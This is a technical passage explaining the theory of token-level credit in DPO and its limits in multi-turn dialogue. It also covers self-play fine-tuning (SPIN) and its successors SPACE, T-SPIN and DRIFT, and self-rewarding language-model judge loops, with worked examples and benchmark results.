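Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the token scores mean. They treat the text so far as a state $s$ and the next token as an action $a$. The next state $s'$ is simply the old text with the new token appended. Each state has a value $V^*(s)$, which is the reward that the best policy can expect from there on, minus the penalties for drift. For the best policy, they show that

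$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

A token's score is thus its own reward plus the change in value that it brings about. Reinforcement learning researchers call this an advantage.

Suppose that in the example the true reward arrives only with the last token, and is 3 for the lid and 0 for the refund. Suppose also that the value is 0.92 at the start and 1.61 after the assistant writes "send". The token "send" then scores 1.61 − 0.92 = 0.69 even though it receives no reward, because it makes a good ending more likely. The value is still 1.61 after "a" and drops to 0 when the response ends. The last token therefore scores 3 − 1.61 = 1.39 for the lid and 0 − 1.61 = −1.61 for the refund, as in the table.

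Adding up the scores cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value at the start. That starting value equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it also cancels when two responses are compared, because both start from the same prompt.

We can't recover the true reward for each token from the policy, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. If "send" had earned an immediate reward of 0.69, "lid" 1.39 and "refund" −1.61, and every state had zero value, every score in the table would be the same. All such reward functions also provably predict the same preferences between responses, so we can't tell them apart by comparing whole responses, however many we compare.

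The theorem describes the best policy for a given reward, but a policy trained on limited data will differ from that optimum. Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is optimal for some reward function. The training data affects how closely that function matches the one people have in mind.

Their evidence that training assigns credit to tokens sensibly is a qualitative demonstration. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant who had been offered $38,000 wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of this post and planted two errors, changing the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. When they coloured each token by its score, the planted errors stood out, while the other tokens' scores stayed roughly the same. An appendix gives two more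 examples, with a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone". The researchers did not measure how often this works across a large set of errors, and they called for larger studies.

The theory can also be tested indirectly. If it holds, searching for the most probable response under the best policy amounts to searching for a high reward. Keeping five candidate texts at each step of the search improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which looks like overoptimisation.

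### How far the token credit can be trusted

Later examples look less tidy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, coloured the tokens of two answers to a school maths problem. The DPO scores were high for line breaks in both the right and the wrong answer, and missed important numbers such as "$7" and "$133". The researchers suggest that a badly trained policy can be confident about a wrong token, and that dividing by the reference model's probability can produce outliers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair in which DPO gave nearly uniform scores, though it marked down several wrong tokens. Both examples were chosen to promote a rival method, so they show that the scores can fail, but not how often.

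Chen and colleagues' own method supports the broader idea that labels on whole responses can be used to assign useful credit to individual tokens. They trained a separate network on ordinary comparisons and used its token scores in reinforcement learning. On maths problems, the resulting policies scored about 5 points higher on average than policies trained with one reward per response.

Some evidence also suggests that log ratios pick out the right tokens when the two models differ in a known way. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gave one model two different prompts, for example one that said the user prefers mornings and one that didn't. The ratio between the two sets of probabilities peaked at the words where the test responses differed. But the difference came from a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO training assigns credit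 to tokens as precisely.

The scores become less reliable when a policy optimises them for too long. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to turn questions into database queries. When the training data contained only the finished queries, DPO made six of ten models less accurate. As one 7-billion-parameter model trained, its accuracy peaked and then fell, while the average implicit reward of its own queries kept rising. The share of its queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one of these, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data received an exceptionally high score. When the data also included written reasoning steps, all ten models improved, and the implicit reward levelled off together with accuracy.

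Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue in *Se-DPO* that oddities such as the high scores for line breaks come from the early stages of training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using ordinary DPO, computed the token scores of 200 samples at 15 points during training, and ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their scores. The top fifth early in training and the top fifth late in training shared only 56% of their tokens, where chance would give 20%. The ranking gradually approached that of the final model. This shows that the scores settle, but they could settle on the wrong tokens, and the paper does not compare them with human judgements of which tokens mattered.

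The paper's method, Se-DPO, multiplies each token's changing score in the loss by a weight, which a small network computes from the size of the score and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The network takes uncertainty into account because the scores fluctuated more where the reference model was unsure of the next token. It adjusts the weights throughout training. In a separate run, the most heavily weighted tokens at the start and end of training overlapped by only 33.6%.

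Se-DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 to 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary DPO. When the weights were computed once, early in training, and then frozen, the win rate was only 41.2%. This suggests that the token scores are informative if one keeps updating them. But Se-DPO lowered the model's average rating on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 8.2 to 6.9. In a similar run with differently labelled data, the model did worst on reasoning, coding and maths, where a single wrong token can spoil an answer.

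*TLRS-DPO* (2026) computes the same token scores and treats high values within a losing response as a sign that the policy is too confident about poor text. So the scores are a reasonable starting point for finding the tokens that matter, but a developer who needs to know which words made a response worse would still have to check them.

### Why the derivation changes in a dialogue

DPO works unchanged on a single turn of a conversation, as long as someone compares two versions of that turn. To avoid collecting such pairs for every turn, a developer might treat a whole session as one long response, compare a session that went well with one that went badly, and add up the scores of all the tokens the model wrote in each. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) named multi-turn conversations as a promising use of their results.

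Their derivation, however, assumes that the model's token fully determines the next state. This is true within a turn. At the end of the turn the user replies, and the same message from the assistant may get a calm answer from one customer and an angry one from another. The best policy can only take the average over possible replies into account, so the formula for a whole turn becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]-V^*(s_t).$$

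Adding this up over a session of $T$ turns and solving for the total reward gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the user's replies turned out than the average reply to the same message. It averages to zero over many possible replies, but it doesn't cancel between two particular sessions. The starting value $V^*(s_1)$ cancels only if both sessions open with the same user message, which is rare in recorded conversations.

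Suppose two grinder conversations are identical through the assistant's message about the refund. One customer then replies calmly, which leaves a value of 2, and the other replies irritably, which leaves a value of 1. If both replies were equally likely, the average value was 1.5, so the calm reply raised it by 0.5 by chance and the irritated reply lowered it by 0.5. If the later turns have equal implicit rewards, the DPO formula gives each session a 50% chance of being preferred. But the true gap in total reward is 1, so the calmer session should be preferred 73% of the time.

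Training can close this gap only by changing the probabilities of the assistant's turns, since nothing else in the loss can change. The turns before the customer's reply are the same in both sessions, so they cancel. DPO would therefore make the recorded turns after the calm reply more probable and those after the irritated reply less probable, even if the assistant handled both customers equally well. Methods that learn from preferences between whole conversations have to correct for differences in how customers happen to reply, or collect enough sessions to tolerate them.

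## Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN)

DPO needs two responses to each prompt, but an ordinary fine-tuning dataset has only one, the target response. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats each target response as the winner and the model's own response to the same prompt as the loser. SPIN trains the model on these pairs, generates new responses with the updated model, and repeats the process for several rounds.

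### A game between an old and a new model

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game between two versions of one language model. The old model, from the previous round, writes a response to every prompt. The new model starts as a copy of the old one, and training adjusts its probabilities so that they distinguish the old model's responses from the targets. In the next round, the new model writes the responses. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real data. In SPIN, a single language model fills both roles.

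One prompt in the SPIN paper asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The target response says it has no current data, but that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The starting model gave percentages for cars (55%), walking (10%), public transport and bikes, all of which it may have made up. SPIN made this answer less probable relative to the target. One round later, the model's answer began, like the target, by saying that it had no current statistics, and it gave no percentages.

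SPIN treats the target as the better response because it comes from the dataset. No person or model judges the two responses, whereas self-rewarding language models grade their own. Even if the starting model's percentages had been correct, training would have made the model less likely to write them. SPIN therefore needs targets that are usually better than what the model writes.

### From the discriminator to the loss

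Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution that the target responses come from and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the old model. A discriminator is a function $f(x,y)$ that should give high scores to targets and low scores to the old model's responses. The simplest way to train it is to maximise the average difference

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big],\qquad y\sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x),\quad y'\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

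This objective has no maximum, because doubling every score doubles the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise $\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)$ with $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, which levels off as the difference grows. Since $\ell(t)=-\log\sigma(t)$, this is the same loss developers use to fit preference models.

The next model should write responses that score highly under $f$ without drifting far from the old model. This is the penalised reward objective again, with $f$ as the reward, the old model as the reference model and $\lambda$ as the penalty weight, so the solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

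$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

With an arbitrary $f$, this could be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights produces. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only discriminators of the form

$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is a language model. The exponential factor is then $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, and multiplying it by $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives $\pi$. The best discriminator of this form therefore contains the next model, and developers can skip the step of optimising a policy against $f$. Putting this form of $f$ into the loss gives the SPIN objective:

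$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the DPO loss with the target as the preferred response, the old model's response as the rejected one, and a reference model that changes every round. Chen and colleagues allow other decreasing, convex functions in place of $\ell$, but the loss matches DPO's only when $\ell$ is the logistic loss.

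Suppose the old model gives a target response a log-probability of −50 and its own response −40, and after some training both are at −45. With $\lambda=0.1$, the difference in reward between the two is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The target is now about 150 times more probable and the model's own response about 150 times less probable, so a small $\lambda$ allows large changes.

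The whole algorithm has three steps per round:

1. For every prompt in the dataset, sample one response from the old model.
2. Starting from the old model's weights, train the new model to minimise the SPIN loss on the pairs of target and sampled response.
3. Replace the old model with the new one.

### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues proved that the target distribution is a fixed point. If the old model already matches $p_{\text{data}}$, no policy has a lower loss than the old model for any value of $\lambda$, so ideal training leaves it unchanged. Targets and sampled responses then come from the same distribution, so any two texts are equally likely to appear in either order. Because $\ell$ is convex, a policy that lowers the loss for one order raises it by at least as much for the reverse order, so the best policy keeps every gap at zero.

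They also proved a weaker converse. If the old model doesn't match the targets, then for small enough values of $\lambda$ some other policy has a lower loss, so training continues. Both results assume that some setting of the network's weights reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly, and neither establishes that repeated rounds lead to the fixed point.

Another theorem says where a round would end if training found the exact minimum. Take two responses $a$ and $b$ to one prompt. The pair appears with $a$ as the target with probability proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)$, and with $b$ as the target with probability proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$. The average loss for the pair is lowest when the gap $f(a)-f(b)$ equals the log of the ratio of these two numbers. This holds for all pairs at once if $f$ equals $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$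 plus a constant. Since $f$ is also $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$, the ideal next model is

$$\pi_{\text{next}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

If a prompt has three possible responses with target probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and old probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the target-to-old ratios are 1.75, 0.5 and 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the update multiplies the old probabilities by these ratios and reaches the target in one round. With $\lambda=2$, it multiplies them by the square roots of the ratios, 1.32, 0.71 and 0.71. The products are 0.529, 0.283 and 0.141, and dividing by their sum gives (0.555, 0.297, 0.148), about halfway to the target.

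### When the ideal update overshoots

Chen and colleagues infer from this theorem that SPIN "naturally converges" to the target distribution. A short calculation shows that this requires a condition on $\lambda$. Taking logarithms of the ideal update gives

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_{\text{next}}}=\Big(1-\frac1\lambda\Big)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}+\text{constant}.$$

The constant cancels when we compare two responses, so each round multiplies the difference between their log ratios by $1-1/\lambda$. The differences shrink to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda > ½$. The table applies the ideal update twice to the three responses.

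| $\lambda$ | Factor $1-1/\lambda$ | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.461, 0.359, 0.180 | 0.511, 0.326, 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.555, 0.297, 0.148 | 0.630, 0.246, 0.123 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.891, 0.073, 0.036 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.200 |
| 0.1 | −9 | nearly 1, 0, 0 | nearly 0, 0.667, 0.333 |

At $\lambda=0.5$ the model alternates between overshooting the target and returning to where it started. At $\lambda=0.1$ the errors change sign and grow ninefold each round, so the model almost always gives the first response after one round and almost never after two. Yet Chen and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ in their first three rounds and raised it to 5 only for the fourth.

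Their models did not swing back and forth like this, probably because training stopped far short of the ideal update. The first round made two passes through 50,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 1,560 updates, at a very low learning rate. If training covers only a fraction $s$ of the distance to the ideal update, measured in log-probabilities, the factor becomes $1-s/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, a run that stops a tenth of the way reaches the target exactly, and any run that stops before a fifth of the way still brings the model closer. Stopping early may therefore have had the same effect as a larger $\lambda$ in the theory. This is a rough picture, because real training moves some log ratios much further than others, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how far theirs had moved.

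The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. With only one target and one sampled response per prompt, a large enough network can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two on every prompt, so the length of training matters more than where the ideal minimum lies. When Chen and colleagues trained for more passes through the data in the first round, the benchmark scores levelled off but did not fall. This is mildly reassuring, but benchmarks measure correct answers and could miss a model that relied too heavily on a few ways of responding.

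### The 2024 experiment

The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Zephyr, which Hugging Face had built by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 chat dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts and target responses from the same set, so SPIN used no targets from outside it. From the second round on, they also reused the previous round's sampled responses, which doubled the number of pairs to 100,000.

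They tested the models on the six benchmarks that made up Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard at the time. The table shows the average score across all six and the scores on three of them: GSM8K (school maths problems), TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and MMLU (broad knowledge).

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
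| One more epoch of ordinary fine-tuning | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO on 62,000 labelled pairs | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

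More than three quarters of the 5-point gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while MMLU fell slightly. The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 0.19. The score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10 over three rounds. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, mostly spent on training rather than generating responses.

The DPO model started from the same checkpoint and learned from pairs labelled by GPT-4. SPIN scored lower than the DPO model after one round and higher from the second round on. Applying DPO after SPIN added 0.89 points, so the GPT-4 labels contained some information that the targets did not.

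SPIN improves on ordinary fine-tuning even though both have the same ideal endpoint, a model that matches $p_{\text{data}}$. Ordinary fine-tuning learns only from the targets, while SPIN also lowers the probability of what the model currently writes, such as the percentages for Southampton. Fresh responses also help. In the SPIN experiments, extending the first round never raised its scores to those of the second, which used newly generated responses.

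Improvement was uneven even in the examples that Chen and colleagues chose to print. One prompt asked whether two street addresses in Bonn were the same place. The starting model wrongly answered yes. After one round, the model still answered yes and added a made-up story about an institute having moved. It answered correctly only after two rounds. Another prompt asked about economic growth in the town of Horsham. The target response disclaimed any knowledge of current data. After three rounds, the model gave a similar disclaimer but then quoted growth rates to one decimal place from a supposed consultancy report.

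A later comparison is less favourable to SPIN. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from the same Zephyr model and tested it on ten benchmarks, some of which Chen and colleagues had not used. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 200,000 targets raised the average from 38.56 to 42.01. SPIN with 50,000 targets peaked at 41.14, about half a point above the 40.65 that ordinary fine-tuning reached with the same 50,000. Much of the benefit from ordinary fine-tuning came on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions and was not among the 2024 benchmarks. The 2024 finding that more fine-tuning made the model worse therefore doesn't hold across set-ups.

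### Limits set by the targets

In theory, SPIN can at best match the target distribution, so the targets limit the model's quality. If a model already writes better responses than the dataset contains, SPIN will still treat the better ones as losers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future methods could let the targets change during training. The SPIN recipe in verl, an open library for training language models, replaces fixed targets with several sampled responses per prompt, which it ranks using an external reward, such as a rule for maths problems. It therefore needs the judgement of quality that the original method avoids.

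The target responses came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, although the 2024 paper presents the responses as human. The experiment therefore shows a 7-billion-parameter model getting better at imitating a stronger model. This weakens the claim that a model can improve without help from a stronger one, but it does not affect the comparison with more fine-tuning on the same dataset.

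UltraChat contains conversations with several exchanges, but Chen and colleagues used only the user's first message and the reply to it. Wang and colleagues did the same in 2026. Neither experiment tests whether SPIN improves replies that depend on earlier turns.

### The vanishing reward gap

Several researchers have found that SPIN's scores stop rising, or decline, after a few rounds. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 triplet study, which come from overlapping teams, give the same explanation. As the model improves, its responses become more like the targets. If a sampled response $y'$ is identical to the target $y$, the two log ratios in the loss cancel, and the loss is 0.69 whatever the policy does. Both papers conclude that any policy is then optimal, so nothing stops the model from drifting.

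This argument is correct for a pair of identical texts, but the papers extend it too far. A model can match the target distribution and still write a different response from the target nearly every time. Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, and each appears half of the time in both the targets and the old model's outputs. With $\lambda=1$, the unchanged model still has the lower average loss, as the fixed-point theorem implies, at 0.69 compared with 0.75 for a policy that moves to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

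Noisy labels are a more likely cause of trouble. Once the model writes about as well as the targets, each pair still has a winner, but the label no longer reflects quality. With only one pair per prompt, the arbitrary labels don't average out, and a model that trains on them for long enough will learn to favour the dataset's particular wording.

The measured declines are also small. The table shows average scores from the two studies. They used different starting models and partly different benchmarks, so only columns from the same study are comparable. T-SPIN is the triplet study's method.

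| | SPIN on Zephyr | T-SPIN on Zephyr | SPIN on Mistral | SPACE on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.56 | 38.56 | 48.42 | 48.42 |
| Round 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 48.51 | 50.18 |
| Round 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 47.82 | 51.48 |
| Round 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 49.33 | 51.83 |
| Round 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 48.61 | 52.03 |
| Round 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 48.57 | 52.43 |

SPIN lost 0.5 points after its peak on Zephyr and 0.8 on Mistral, though some of this could be chance. Both papers report five rounds of SPIN on Zephyr with 50,000 UltraChat responses, but the final IFEval score is 22.88 in one and 11.75 in the other, a difference that alone would shift a ten-benchmark average by 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues saw no decline over four rounds, but they had cut the learning rate in the third round and raised $\lambda$ in the fourth. By the final round, the newer methods beat SPIN by 2.9 points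 on Zephyr and 3.9 on Mistral, which is more than these fluctuations.

### Classifying single responses

SPACE replaces the comparison of two responses with a yes-or-no question about each one. It borrows from noise contrastive estimation, an older statistical technique that learns a distribution by separating its samples from artificial noise. Here, the old model's responses serve as the noise. If there are $\mu$ of them for every target, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response is a target as

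$$P(\text{target}\mid x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\mu\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training puts the policy $\pi$ in the place of $p_{\text{data}}$ and makes the correct classifications as probable as possible. With one sampled response per target and $r(x,y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)+\log\sigma\big(-r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

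Each response now has its own term in the loss, so a pair of identical texts no longer gives a constant loss. The loss for such a pair is 1.39 if the policy leaves the text's probability unchanged and 1.63 if it raises the reward to 1. Wang and colleagues proved that the ideal solution is the target distribution and that a model that has reached it stays there. SPIN's ideal update has both properties at $\lambda=1$, so these theorems don't explain why SPACE works better in practice.

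The rewards during training are a better clue. Under SPIN, the average reward of the targets fell in the first round, and the gap between it and the reward of the model's own responses widened only because the latter fell faster. DPO can likewise lower the rewards of both winners and losers, with the losers' falling faster. Under SPACE, the targets became more probable in the first round, and their rewards stayed near zero in later rounds.

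On Mistral, SPACE gained over 8 points on GSM8K and 12 on IFEval. On Zephyr, it led SPIN by only 0.2 points after three rounds (48.46 against 48.25) and by 1.7 after five. Scores on Zephyr also fell in later rounds with self-play versions of two other losses that depend on gaps. One, based on a method called IPO, rose from 44.88 to 46.70 in two rounds but had fallen to 44.76 after five.

The researchers also tried sampling three or seven responses per target. This helped in the first round, where three responses raised the average score from 50.18 to 51.25. By the third round all the versions scored about 51.8, while training with seven responses took nearly four times as long.

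### Adding a response from the starting model

T-SPIN adds a third response $y_0$, which the starting model writes once, before any training. The loss asks for the target to beat the old model's response, and for the old model's response to beat the starting model's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big)+w\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

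Even when $y$ and $y'$ are the same, the second term depends on the policy. The experiments used $\alpha=1$ and $w=0.1$, except in the first round, where $w$ was 0 because $y'$ and $y_0$ came from the same model.

The loss also has no reference model. Wang and colleagues removed it because a response can have a high reward under SPIN and still be improbable. In the second round of SPIN, the target had a higher reward but a lower probability than the model's own response in nearly half of the pairs. They see this as a mismatch between training and generation. But if a model matched the target distribution exactly, the target would still be less probable in about half of the pairs, so the figure doesn't prove there is a problem.

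In an ablation, T-SPIN without the third response averaged 41.79 after five rounds, compared with 40.62 for SPIN and 43.47 for full T-SPIN. Dropping the reference model thus accounts for about 1.2 of the 2.9 points gained over SPIN, and adding the third response for the other 1.7. Nearly nine tenths of T-SPIN's total gain over the starting model came from GSM8K and IFEval. With 50,000 targets and two rounds, T-SPIN scored 42.56, slightly above the 42.01 that ordinary fine-tuning reached with all 200,000.

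The drawback is that T-SPIN loses SPIN's fixed point. If we apply the calculation behind SPIN's ideal update to the first term of the new loss, we get $\pi_{\text{next}}\propto(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_{\text{old}})^{1/\alpha}$. If the old model already matches the targets, this ratio is 1 for every response, and the ideal next model would give all possible texts the same probability. In the example with three responses, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the second term is too weak at $w=0.1$ to change this much. Training was evidently short enough to keep the models far from this uniform distribution, since their scores rose in every round. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a model trained for much longer would stay near its targets.

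### Training only on the differences

SPIN also treats a response as a single block, even if most of it is correct. In long texts, the loss may therefore cover only a few errors and many tokens that need no correction. In *DRIFT*, a 2026 conference paper, Liao, Song and Lu try to focus training on the errors. Their program finds the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order, with gaps allowed, in both the target and the model's response. It removes these shared tokens from both texts and applies the SPIN loss to the rest.

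For the pair "I'll send a lid today" and "I'll send a refund today", masking the shared tokens would leave only "lid" and "refund". The scores of the opening words already cancel in SPIN's loss, as they do in DPO. Masking does affect shared tokens after the first difference, such as "today", whose probability can depend on whether "lid" or "refund" came before. Because the method matches tokens rather than meanings, it still counts a good paraphrase as an error.

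DRIFT adds a second loss for words that belong in the response but may appear in a different place. For each distinct token in the target, this loss takes the highest probability the model assigns to that token at any position in the response, and penalises the model if that maximum is low. A summary that mentions the right name in the wrong sentence therefore gets partial credit.

Liao and colleagues tested DRIFT on summarisation with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They report improvements of up to 16% on SAMSum, a collection of chat dialogues with summaries, and better results than both SPIN and ordinary fine-tuning. Summaries suit the method well because they reuse many words from the target. The masking doesn't address the vanishing gap, since a response identical to its target leaves no tokens to compare. Like SPACE and T-SPIN, DRIFT still assumes that the target is the better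 response, so the dataset still limits how well a model can perform with any of the three methods.

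## Judges and preference models inside self-improvement loops

SPIN counts the dataset's target response as the winner even when the model has written something better. For the model to exceed the quality of the dataset, the training loop needs a way to rank the model's own responses. Developers use a prompted judge or a preference model for this, and in some loops the model being trained also acts as the judge.

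### From a written verdict to a reward

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted the judge to score each response out of five. A response earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total, which a program extracts as the reward.

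Because the program samples the judge's words, the same response can get different totals on different runs. Yuan and colleagues therefore scored each response three times and averaged the scores. If the refund message in the grinder conversation gets 2, 2 and 3 points, its reward is 2.33.

A judge model's agreement with humans depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. With the additive scale, an ordinary fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. With an older prompt that described five levels of quality as multiple-choice options, the same model agreed on only 26.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the older prompt probably produced many tied scores, which can't match a ranking. A prompt tuned against human labels may also not work as well on new data. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 code directories used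 to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

A judge can also compare two responses to the same context and pick the better one. A typical prompt, reprinted in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), includes instructions to ignore the responses' order and length and the assistants' names. Judges don't always follow these instructions, so developers run each comparison twice, with the responses swapped the second time. For example, a judge might give the offer of a new lid an 80% chance of being better than the refund message when the offer comes first, but 56% when it comes second. The average, 68%, favours neither position. If the judge returns only a verdict and the verdict changes with the order, the program can record a tie.

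Scoring responses one at a time avoids bias from the order in which they are shown, and it needs fewer calls to the judge than comparing them in pairs. With five responses, scoring takes five calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 20.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as both writer and judge. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses to opening questions and 1,630 examples of judging. They made the judging examples from questions for which people had ranked several responses. A fine-tuned model wrote justifications and scores for these responses, and they kept the outputs that agreed with the human ranking. The loop therefore started with a judge that had already learned from human preferences.

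In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt and scored them with the five-point rubric. If the scores differed, the highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. DPO then trained the model on these pairs, and the updated model wrote and scored the next batch of responses. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The loop also relied on Claude 2, an outside model, which compared successive checkpoints to decide when each round should stop.

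| | Fine-tuned without judging examples | Start of the loop | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | not reported | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average response length in characters | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
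| GSM8K (school maths) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

The win rate doubled, but the responses also became more than twice as long, and GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, was known to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may have contributed. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each response, and the later models again had the larger advantage over the fine-tuned baseline. This check was small, but it suggests that length doesn't explain the whole gain. The model improved little in maths and reasoning.

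The model's judging also improved, though mostly before the loop began. The examples built from human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3.0. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the later improvement came from the model getting better at following instructions in general, since the loop never trained it on judging.

The low-scoring responses mattered too. When the researchers added only the high-scoring responses to the fine-tuning data, the model did not improve.

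### Whether the judging keeps up

Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of post-training that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback. It also gives the policy time to find the judge's weaknesses. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to prevent this by also making the model a meta-judge, which compares its own judgements. DPO then trains the model on the better and worse judgements as well as on responses. The method also limits how much responses grow in length. It outperformed self-rewarding, and the model's verdicts correlated better with those of people and GPT-4. The gains still slowed in later rounds. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to a likely mismatch between the model's own responses and the human-written ones on which it first learned to judge.

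Loops can also stall because the chosen and rejected responses become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the gap between their scores shrank ninefold over two rounds in a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper proposes using responses from earlier and later versions of the model, much as T-SPIN keeps a response from the starting model.

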